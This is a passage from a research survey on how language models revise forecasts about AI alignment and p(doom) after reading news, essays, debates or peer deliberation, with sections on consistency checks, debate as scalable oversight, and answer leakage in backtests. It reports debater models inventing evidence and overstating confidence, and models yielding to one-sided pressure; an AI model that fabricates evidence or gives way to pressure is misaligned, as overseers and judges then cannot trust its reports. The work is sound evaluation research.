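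Another possible standard is how far well-informed people move. Yuan and colleagues used it in EvolveCast, their benchmark of 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items. They took forecasters' comments on the questions, searched for the article from the week before each comment that best matched it, and gave the model the article's title and headline. They compared the model's shift with the crowd's, rather than with the outcome, because a forecaster can be right to remain unsure about something that later happens.

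Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, often moved in the right direction but not far enough, though the evidence on direction is weaker than this suggests. When they sorted shifts into up, down and unchanged, the models' probabilities matched the crowd only 21% to 35% of the time, and random guessing would match about a third of the time. The two largest reasoning models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, matching the crowd 47% and 49% of the time.

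The method probably accounts for some of the mismatch. The models stated their confidence in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of two or three percentage points, but changes that small in the crowd's forecast still counted. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that 100% became 0.73, which makes the sizes of the shifts hard to compare. The crowd could read everything published that week, while the model saw one headline. But missing news can't fully explain the mismatch, because adding the earlier headlines made the two largest reasoning models agree with the crowd slightly less often.

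These shifts are small, but other experiments found large ones, such as the changes in political answers after Geng and colleagues' models read whole books. One reason for the difference is that a headline contains much less information than a book, and a persuasive text supports one position throughout.

Models may also respond too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people made both errors and language models over-reacted to weak signals. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found signs of under-reaction to strong evidence in models too. When market prices implied near certainty, models gave less extreme probabilities, even with those prices in the prompt. But that analysis covered only outcomes that happened, so any less extreme probability would have looked like a mistake. If both tendencies are real, a model could under-react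 to a decisive news report and over-react to a confident essay.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule, so EvolveCast is a poor guide to how current models respond to news.

Evidence from newer models suggests that missing information is often a bigger problem than misreading it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days and later gave the same results to four models. All four were less accurate than the market. In the cases with the largest gaps, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. A model that seems to under-react may not have seen the information that moved other forecasters.

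### Checking forecasts against one another

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.50 that researchers will solve alignment before 2040 and, in a separate conversation, 0.60 that they won't. Someone could sell a bet that pays $1 on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. This guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, exists only because the forecasts contradict each other.

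Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used arbitrage to measure inconsistency. They imagined a market whose prices change as people bet, which keeps the profit finite. If p is the forecast for yes and r is the forecast for no, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)].

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 score about 0.01, the threshold at which a pair fails the check. Their sum differs from 1 by 0.10. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.10, but that pair scores 0.057 because the same error matters more near 0 or 1.

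Another of the ten checks applies the martingale rule to a possible future event. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that researchers will find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems by 2030. It gives alignment a 60% chance of being solved if they do and a 25% chance if they don't. Its overall forecast should be 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.32. If an essay raises the overall forecast to 0.45 but leaves the other three answers unchanged, the forecast no longer matches the 0.32 those answers imply.

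Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. The correlations for all the checks combined ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations for individual checks varied much more, ranging from −0.11 to 0.77 for the check based on the martingale rule. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

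Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found inconsistencies in newer models too. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about stock returns. In one particularly bad case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range.

In GPT-OSS-120B, the model studied most closely, adding a relevant company headline to the prompt made the forecasts significantly less consistent, and so did adding a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Asking all 14 related questions in one prompt removed almost all the inconsistency. In an alignment test, researchers should therefore ask the questions separately if they want to find out whether an essay has disturbed the model's forecasts.

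These checks can be run before outcomes are known, and Andrews and Sarkar applied them to returns up to ten years ahead. But passing them doesn't show that a forecast is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, and one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A forecaster that never changes its forecasts satisfies the martingale rule. Two models could pass every check in this section while one gives alignment a 5% chance of being solved and the other gives it 95%.

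## Putting the question to a debate

When one model gives alignment a 5% chance and another gives it 95%, a natural next step is to have them debate. Unlike most single essays, a debate presents both sides. Its transcript still needs the same controls as an essay, because it can inform a model that reads it before forecasting, direct the model's attention or signal which answer people want.

Researchers use the word "debate" for several different arrangements.

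| Arrangement | What the models do | Who gives the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | Two models argue for opposite answers | A judge that took no part |
| Debate with self-reports | Two models argue for opposite answers | The debaters |
| One-sided advocacy | One model or person argues for one answer | The model on the receiving end |
| Deliberation | Models forecast separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and revise | Every model, often combined into a median |

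Many papers on "multi-agent debate" actually study deliberation, in which a model is free to change its answer. In a debate, a model has to defend its assigned answer even if the other side has the better case.

### A judged debate, turn by turn

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a format that a researcher could adapt to the question about alignment before 2040:

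1. A judge model reads the question and the resolution criteria and gives a forecast.
2. The researcher gives the essay to two copies of another model and tells one to argue for yes and the other for no. The judge doesn't get the essay.
3. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time, so neither sees the other's. They can quote the essay, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.
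4. In each of two more rounds, the debaters read everything from the earlier rounds and again write up to 150 words at the same time.
5. The judge reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long, and gives a new forecast.

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges picked one of two answers instead of giving a probability. The forecast at the start follows the design of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which judges gave an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate.

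Judges can favour an argument because of where it appears in the transcript. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time. If a judge forecasts 0.40 when the case for yes comes first and 0.32 when it comes second, the researcher should report the average, 0.36, and note the 0.08 difference between the orders. Having the debaters write each round at the same time removes a related advantage, because a debater who goes second can answer an argument its opponent has just made.

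Swapping sides controls for differences between the debaters. If the forecast rises after Claude argues for yes and GPT argues for no, Claude may simply be more persuasive. Running the debate again with the sides reversed and averaging the results largely cancels that advantage. This doesn't correct for one answer being easier to defend, and it shouldn't, because the true answer may be easier to defend.

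None of these swaps isolates the essay's effect, because two debaters could change the judge's forecasts without it. To isolate it, the researcher needs to run more debates in which the debaters are given a placebo text instead, and compare the judge's forecasts after the two sets.

Carro and colleagues required debaters to keep to the general position behind their assigned answer, because models that have learned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same view and differ only in wording. This rule would be useful in debates on alignment, where both debaters could easily end up agreeing that the future is uncertain, leaving the judge no opposing arguments to compare.

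### Why success on reading questions doesn't carry over

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly with no help, 54% after questioning a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

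*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, also 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but had little or no advantage over the judge alone when nobody had hidden information.

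We can infer little about forecasts from these results because the story contained the answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so a debater could often settle the question by quoting the story. A verified quotation from an essay on alignment would prove only that the essayist wrote it, and both debaters could probably find one that helped them.

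The judge in an alignment test could also read the essay. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it read the story and 76% when it saw only a debate, so debate made up for part of the missing information. When nothing is hidden from the judge, an alignment question is more like Kenton and colleagues' other tasks, on which debate helped little.

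### Judges with nothing hidden from them

Carro and colleagues' experiment is closer to forecasting because their debaters had no secret text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser made no significant difference.

Model judges benefited less from debate than human judges did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The comparison with people is uneven because these models already knew most of the answers. Still, a model can become less accurate when it judges a debate, and this would be hard to notice on a contested question, which has no agreed answer to check against.

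Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim improved human judges' answers on a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. So we shouldn't assume that a debate about whether researchers will solve alignment would improve forecasts on a narrower question, such as whether they will learn to detect deception.

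*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2024) is an earlier test of whether reading a debate changes a model's answers to contested questions. A neutral copy of a model rated its agreement with a claim about politics, society or misinformation from −10 to 10, read a four-turn debate between two other copies, and rated the claim again. The researchers also collected 20 repeated ratings without a debate and tested rephrased versions of the questions, to compare the debate's effect with ordinary variation.

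They report averages for 14 combinations of model and language. The debate moved the ratings by more than the standard deviation of the repeated answers in 11 of them, and by more than rephrasing did in 13. The largest average shift was 8.8 points on the 21-point scale.

In another version, Rennard and colleagues told the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly. If the models were weighing the arguments, a poor defence should have made them move further from that opinion. The average shift was larger in nine of the 14 combinations and smaller in five, which is weak evidence that the quality of the arguments mattered. An alignment test could also include a deliberately weak debater to check whether the model weighs the arguments. It should use a different speaking order, though, because the second speaker always had the last word in Rennard and colleagues' debates.

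Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, explain why a judge may learn nothing from a debate. By Bayes' rule, a message should change the judge's forecast only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. A debater with an assigned side tries to win whether or not that side is correct. If it would write the same message either way, the judge should ignore the message. Chen and colleagues prove that competition between debaters can't by itself rule out this outcome. Debate helps only when the debater on the true side has better arguments, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

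Real judges can also do worse after a debate than if they had ignored it. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models debate whether an answer by GPT-4 contained an error. For four of the six pairs, the debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model alone, on a 100-point measure that gives extra weight to missed errors. The debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Chen and colleagues got better results when they asked debaters to concede correct points, add missing information and support their claims with quotations that a program could check. Those instructions would suit a debate about an essay, because the program could at least detect misquotations.

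### What arguing does to the debaters

Taking a side in a debate seems to distort a model's confidence, so asking the debaters for their forecasts may not be a good substitute for using a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three rounds, each debater privately stated its probability of winning.

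The average probability that debaters gave themselves of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' probabilities should add up to 100%, but by the end they added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both debaters put their chances at 75% or more.

Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points, though their confidence still started at 67%.

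This pattern is a good reason not to treat a debater's number as its forecast, even though confidence in winning a debate isn't the same as confidence that one's side is right, and these models are more than a year old. A researcher who still wants those numbers should ask both debaters for the probability that the answer is yes. If two copies of a model start at 0.30 and finish at 0.45 and 0.20 after writing and reading the same debate, the 0.25 gap reflects their assigned sides.

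The other risk is that a debater gives in to its opponent. Geng and colleagues, whose reading experiments showed large shifts in political answers, also had models from different developers argue about moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. In a one-sided version, one model tried to persuade the other with a particular technique. The table shows the results of the debates and of one-sided persuasion with information.

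| Model | Answers changed, debate | Answers changed, persuasion | Movement on 0–100 scale, debate | Movement on 0–100 scale, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 13.4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 18.0 | 18.8 |

Arguing its own side did little to make a model harder to sway. GPT-5 changed its answer less often in debates than under persuasion, but its answers moved just as far on the scale. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer more often in debates.

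GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when its opponent used information and 65.7% when its opponent appealed to empathy, a smaller gap than we might expect if models responded only to evidence. Empathy can be a fair reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma, but it has no bearing on whether researchers will solve alignment by 2040. A forecasting test that used both techniques could therefore show whether models distinguish between them.

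In the one-sided conversations, most of the change in stated opinions came early. Geng and colleagues don't describe a neutral conversation of the same length, so some of these changes could be due to noise or the length of the conversation. They also used questions on which models tend to disagree, which probably made the answers easier to change.

### Deliberation on real forecasts

The best direct evidence about forecasts comes from a study of deliberation between models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Three models forecast each question separately, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one model.

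The researchers also extracted up to three pieces of background information for each question from Metaculus comments. They either gave every model all of it or gave each model a different piece.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
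| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation helped the mixed groups a little. Their log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which is equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the actual outcome from 0.606 to 0.618. Only one of the four results was statistically significant, and it wouldn't have been after a Bonferroni correction for four tests (a threshold of 0.0125). The copies also had a second attempt and their scores got slightly worse, so a second attempt alone isn't enough to improve a forecast.

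The background information didn't significantly improve the forecasts, even before the models deliberated. There may have been little worth combining, so we can't tell whether models can combine what they separately know. The information looked relevant to Schneider and Schramm, so an essay that looks relevant to a reader may also fail to improve a model's forecasts.

The gain in the mixed groups may not have required any discussion. A model given two other forecasts can improve its own by moving towards them, without using the reasons behind them. A researcher can check for this by comparing the forecasts after deliberation with a plain average of the original ones.

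### Why talking to copies may not help

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for why copies gain so little. They call the process debate, but it is deliberation in the sense used here because the models have no assigned sides.

In their model, each participant's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Suppose three copies each have a weight of 3 on yes and 7 on no, which gives yes a probability of 3/10 = 0.30. Each copy picks an answer at random according to these probabilities. It then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

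The three copies will produce 0.9 yes answers on average, so each copy's expected probability after reading them is

(3 + 0.9)/(10 + 3) = 0.30.

The probability can still change a lot in a single group. If all three copies answer yes, it rises to 6/13, or 0.46, and if none does, it falls to 3/13, or 0.23. Over many groups these changes cancel out, so the probabilities form a martingale. If the copies start with too low a probability for the correct answer, more rounds won't raise it on average.

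More generally, if a participant has a total weight of W and a probability of p, and reads n answers from a group whose average probability is m, its expected new probability is

(Wp + nm)/(W + n).

This equals p only if m = p. The theorem therefore assumes that the average belief in the answers a participant reads matches its own, which is reasonable for identical copies but not for different models. A participant at 0.30 in a group that averages 0.50 would expect to move to (3 + 1.5)/13 = 0.35. Choi and colleagues show that a group-level measure of belief still stays constant on average in mixed groups, so diversity alone doesn't guarantee progress in their theoretical model.

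The theorem also assumes that models treat each answer as a fresh observation of equal value, whatever reasons come with it. This is a poor way to weigh the opinions of copies, which tend to make the same mistakes, and it ignores the arguments that models are supposed to exchange when they deliberate. If correct answers tend to come with better reasons and models are swayed by those reasons, deliberation can do better than the theorem predicts.

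Choi and colleagues found little sign of this. Across seven tests, one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 72.1%, a majority vote among five copies that never communicated averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine discussion formats averaged 73.8%. For forecasts, the equivalent of a majority vote is the plain average of the copies' forecasts.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Models respond to each other's reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues separated the messages that copies of a model sent one another into answers and reasoning. In Qwen3.5 9B, the reasoning alone moved a copy more than twice as far towards its peer's answer as the answer alone did. The theorem therefore omits the larger part of the copies' influence on one another.

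That influence barely improved accuracy. Batra and colleagues compared deliberation with a control in which three copies reconsidered the same question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. On questions with a known answer, deliberation was more accurate than a simple vote by about one percentage point in two models. In a third model the difference was half a point, which was inconclusive. Deliberation also led all three copies to agree on a wrong answer more often than the control did, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points.

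We can express the loss of independence as a number. If r is the correlation between the copies' being right or wrong, three copies are worth

3/(1 + 2r)

independent voters. With no correlation they are worth three, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after 12 rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after 12 rounds of separate reflection.

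These were small open models answering knowledge, moral and safety questions, so the numbers may differ for forecasts by current frontier models. The control is still worth copying because it separates the effect of other models' arguments from the effect of thinking again. If three copies start at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 on an alignment question and all finish at 0.30, their agreement isn't new evidence for 0.30.

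### Giving each model different evidence

One way to keep models from converging on a single opinion is to give them different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 resolved Polymarket questions. Each question came with up to 20 documents. All three copies read the most relevant half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities, and forecast again.

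The average of their final forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1647, compared with 0.1815 when the copies read everything and also exchanged numbers. Always forecasting 23.2%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.1782. None of the nine other methods in the study beat that constant forecast.

Li and colleagues credit the divided evidence, but when they gave all the copies the same documents and hid only their numbers, the score was 0.1649, almost identical to the result with divided evidence. On these questions, withholding the numbers was enough. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the evidence did help, with a score of 0.2212 against 0.2426.

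The discussion added little. Copies that each had part of the evidence scored 0.1698 before they exchanged anything, and the improvement to 0.1647 after the discussion wasn't statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from averaging separate readings.

Dividing information among models can also make their answers much less accurate. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a test in which each model in a group held part of the information needed to answer a question. Across 15 models, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single model with all the information was right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues' copies had a much easier task because they all had the most relevant documents and could pass the others on in full.

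For alignment questions, a researcher could give each of three models a different essay, let them exchange arguments without numbers, and average their forecasts. This might produce a better forecast, but it would make the effect of any one essay harder to measure.

Another useful check is whether the group's final forecast falls outside the range of its members' first forecasts. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that this happens in some model families, although simple averaging can't produce it. Leaving the range is sometimes justified. If two models start at 0.50 and each reads independent evidence that justifies raising its forecast to 0.70, combining the evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33 twice and gives 0.84. But if both models read the same essay, that evidence should count only once, and a group forecast of 0.84 would need another explanation.

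### Gemini's rise from 30% to 80%

A forum post by a retired software developer describes a much larger change in p(doom). The developer asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini six questions about advanced AI, and had them make the strongest case for and against each one before stating their own view. The developer then pressed them on "managed abdication", a scenario in which people hand more and more decisions to well-aligned AI until they can't take control back. Gemini's p(doom) rose from 30% to 80%, ChatGPT's rose from 45% to 55%, and Claude's stayed at 60%.

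The second stage was one-sided advocacy, although the author describes the method as adversarial dialectic. The author, whose own estimate was 75%, kept challenging reasons for hope. Gemini wrote that the author had "successfully cornered the logic of my own model". A model could easily write that sentence in response to either pressure or a good argument.

The conversation would have to multiply the odds by more than nine to justify a move from 30% to 80%. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because a table in the post gives Gemini's first estimate as 40% but still lists the increase as 50 points.

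The meaning of "doom" may have changed too. By the end, it included "managed abdication", a future in which people live comfortably but have lost control, and the post attributes about 70 of Gemini's final 80 percentage points to that outcome. The author acknowledges that people could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as doom. If Gemini's first answer covered only extinction or a violent takeover, the two forecasts were for different outcomes. Stating a fixed definition before both forecasts would have prevented this.

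The author reports one line of questioning per model, so we can't tell how much Gemini's answer would vary between conversations. The experiment also had no neutral conversation of the same length for comparison. GPT-4o's forecasts about alignment drifted when a user just repeated the question, and Gemini's might have done the same.

The most informative missing control is a questioner who argues just as hard for the other side. If an optimist could have talked Gemini down to 10%, the rise to 80% would mainly reflect which side was pushing. The author could also have removed the questioner's name and own estimate from both transcripts, then shown them to new copies of Gemini and asked for a forecast, so that the copies read the same arguments without anyone pressing them to agree.

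## Testing the method on questions with known answers

We can't yet tell whether Gemini's p(doom) was more accurate at 80% than at 30%, because the question hasn't resolved. But researchers can test whether giving a model an essay on a question that has resolved makes its forecast more accurate. If it doesn't, we have little reason to trust the shift that an essay on alignment produces.

### The procedure

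A validation run repeats the planned alignment test on questions whose outcomes the researcher can look up:

1. Choose yes-or-no questions that resolved after the model's release, about half of them yes and half no.
2. For each question, find two texts from before the outcome, one arguing for yes and the other for no.
3. Ask for the forecast with no text, with a placebo text and with each essay, using the same instructions and number of runs as the alignment test.
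4. Calculate the shifts and compare them with the outcomes.

Every question has an essay on each side, so half of the essays argue for something that turned out to be false. The test can therefore detect a model that follows whatever it reads. If every essay moves the model's forecast 10 points in the direction the essay argues for, its average Brier score gets worse by 0.01, by the same arithmetic as for prompts that move forecasts both ways.

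The essays for the false answer have to be good, and recent writing about AI provides plenty. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them underestimated the speed of progress, including the figures for the end of 2026 in Todd's own March 2025 article. Company leaders slightly overestimated the speed. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18, so essays that were too optimistic about speed can come from their writing. If no suitable essay exists, someone who doesn't know the outcome can write one.

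### The base-rate trap

A text can improve the average Brier score without telling the model anything about the individual questions. Suppose a model answers 0.20 to every question, and a text raises every forecast to 0.30. Whether the score improves depends only on how many of the events happen.

| Share of events that happen | Mean Brier score at 0.20 | Mean Brier score at 0.30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
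| 15% | 0.130 | 0.150 | +0.020 |
| 25% | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.280 | 0.250 | −0.030 |
| 50% | 0.340 | 0.290 | −0.050 |

The last row shows that balancing the set isn't enough, because a low forecaster looks better after any push upwards. The researcher also has to measure whether the text helps the model tell true cases from false ones:

separation = average shift on questions that resolved yes − average shift on questions that resolved no

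In the table, the separation is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 in every row. It is also zero for a model that moves equally towards every essay, because the shifts from the two essays on each question cancel out. If the model moves 0.10 towards the essays that proved right and ignores the others, its average shift is +0.05 on the yes questions and −0.05 on the no questions, so the separation is 0.10.

The shifts should be in log-odds. Suppose the model starts at 0.50 on the questions that resolved yes and 0.10 on those that resolved no, and a text multiplies all the odds by 1.53. The forecasts rise by 0.105 and 0.045, to 0.605 and 0.145, so the separation in probability is 0.06 even though the text had the same effect on every question. In log-odds, both shifts are 0.43 and the separation is zero.

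Using equal numbers of yes and no questions gives a more precise measure of the separation between forecasts on the two groups. With 15 yes and 85 no questions, the standard error of the separation is 40% larger than with 50 of each. But if such events are normally rare, balancing makes a well-calibrated forecaster seem to give probabilities that are too low, so Brier scores need to be reweighted to the original proportions.

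*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with averaging over very different questions. Suppose half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores better, at about 0.10. The researcher should therefore report results for rare and common events separately.

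Questions about AI progress are especially lopsided. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI has since solved one. On a set of such questions, almost any essay arguing that AI will advance quickly would appear to improve forecasts. Many of the outcomes also depend on the same overall pace of progress, so 50 correct answers may amount to one correct guess about that pace. Using questions from several periods and fields reduces this risk.

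### Answers hidden in the questions and texts

Answers can leak to the model through its training data, the prompt or a search. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. They found this sort of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing set of past questions and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could by now have confirmed either a yes or a no. In 2026, this rule excludes "Will AI do X before 2030?" even if AI has already done X.

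Questions that people write from news reports after the event tend to give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly.

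The essays can also leak later information. Web pages can be edited or pick up new comments and sidebars while keeping their original publication dates. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. An archived copy is safer, but it can also be too recent. Todd links to a copy of the March 2025 article archived in February 2026, so a validation run would need an earlier one.

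Search engines also rank old pages by what is important now. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 still prominently showed the city's virology institute. A researcher looking for old essays about AI has the same problem, because people may still recommend the essays that proved right. A fixed rule, such as taking the earliest suitable essay on each side from a dated archive, helps prevent this.

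A forecasting system that can search the web might find the outcome of a past question. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example of why claims based on past questions deserve suspicion. One system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and pages with unreliable dates may have leaked some answers. The system also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts didn't get.

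### Answers in the model's memory

A model may have learned the answer to a question in training, even if the text it is given doesn't reveal it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through a model's inputs from leakage through its weights, and notes that hiding later information from the prompt doesn't prevent leakage through the weights.

A model's training data may include events after the developer's stated cutoff. GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which was consistent with its official cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't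 later add news to the model's hidden instructions.

Even a vague memory can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information pulls the honest forecast h part of the way towards the outcome y:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

Here w ranges from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete memorization). Leakage multiplies the error by 1 − w, and therefore the Brier score by (1 − w)². If w is 0.5, the model gets 75% of the improvement that complete memorization would give. For example, if an event happened, a forecast that would have been 0.30 without leakage becomes 0.65, and its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.12.

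Leakage also distorts the shift an essay causes. If w is the same with and without the essay, leakage multiplies the shift by 1 − w. More worryingly, the essay might raise w by making the model more likely to recall what happened. Suppose the model's forecast without leakage would be 0.30 whether or not it read the essay, but the essay raises w from 0.2 to 0.5. The actual forecast then rises from 0.44 to 0.65, which could be mistaken for an effect of the argument. An essay arguing for the wrong answer could raise w too, and the model would then appear to have recognized that the argument was bad.

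Zhang and Stadie show that leakage matters most when an outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Many recent AI milestones meet both conditions.

A common check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, but it can mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, which the check would treat as leakage. Models legitimately have more information about the circumstances of events close to their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from memorized outcomes.

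They suggest two alternatives. One looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually while knowledge of outcomes stops there. The other compares the tested model with a control model that was trained too early to know any of the outcomes. If both models' errors grow over time, the extra growth in the tested model's errors estimates its leakage. The control has to be good enough to benefit from recent knowledge itself, or the method will overestimate leakage. With these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage in frontier models, and no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five models that had looked suspicious under the simple check.

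### Telling the model to forget

Many researchers instruct a model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave a model the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation at a past date and asked it to forecast one of them a year ahead. They told the model not to use any knowledge from the three years before that date or later, except the figures provided.

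For example, one prompt gave today's date as May 15, 2005, listed an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and included an instruction to use no other knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A second prompt moved the forecast to February 2030 and changed the dates of the figures to match, but was otherwise the same. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts for both.

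Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 runs of each prompt, on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. No model passed for any of the three variables, even after a correction for the number of dates. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. When the prompt gave the true date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no later events and sounded reasonable. But when the prompt dated the same figures 2030, DeepSeek gave more weight to inflation.

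All three models also failed a second version of the test, in which the cutoff was the forecast date. That failure is harder to interpret, because a model can legitimately know more about 2021 than about 2030, for example that a pandemic was under way. But some explanations showed knowledge of later events. For August 2008, Qwen3 cited a collapse in oil prices that had barely begun.

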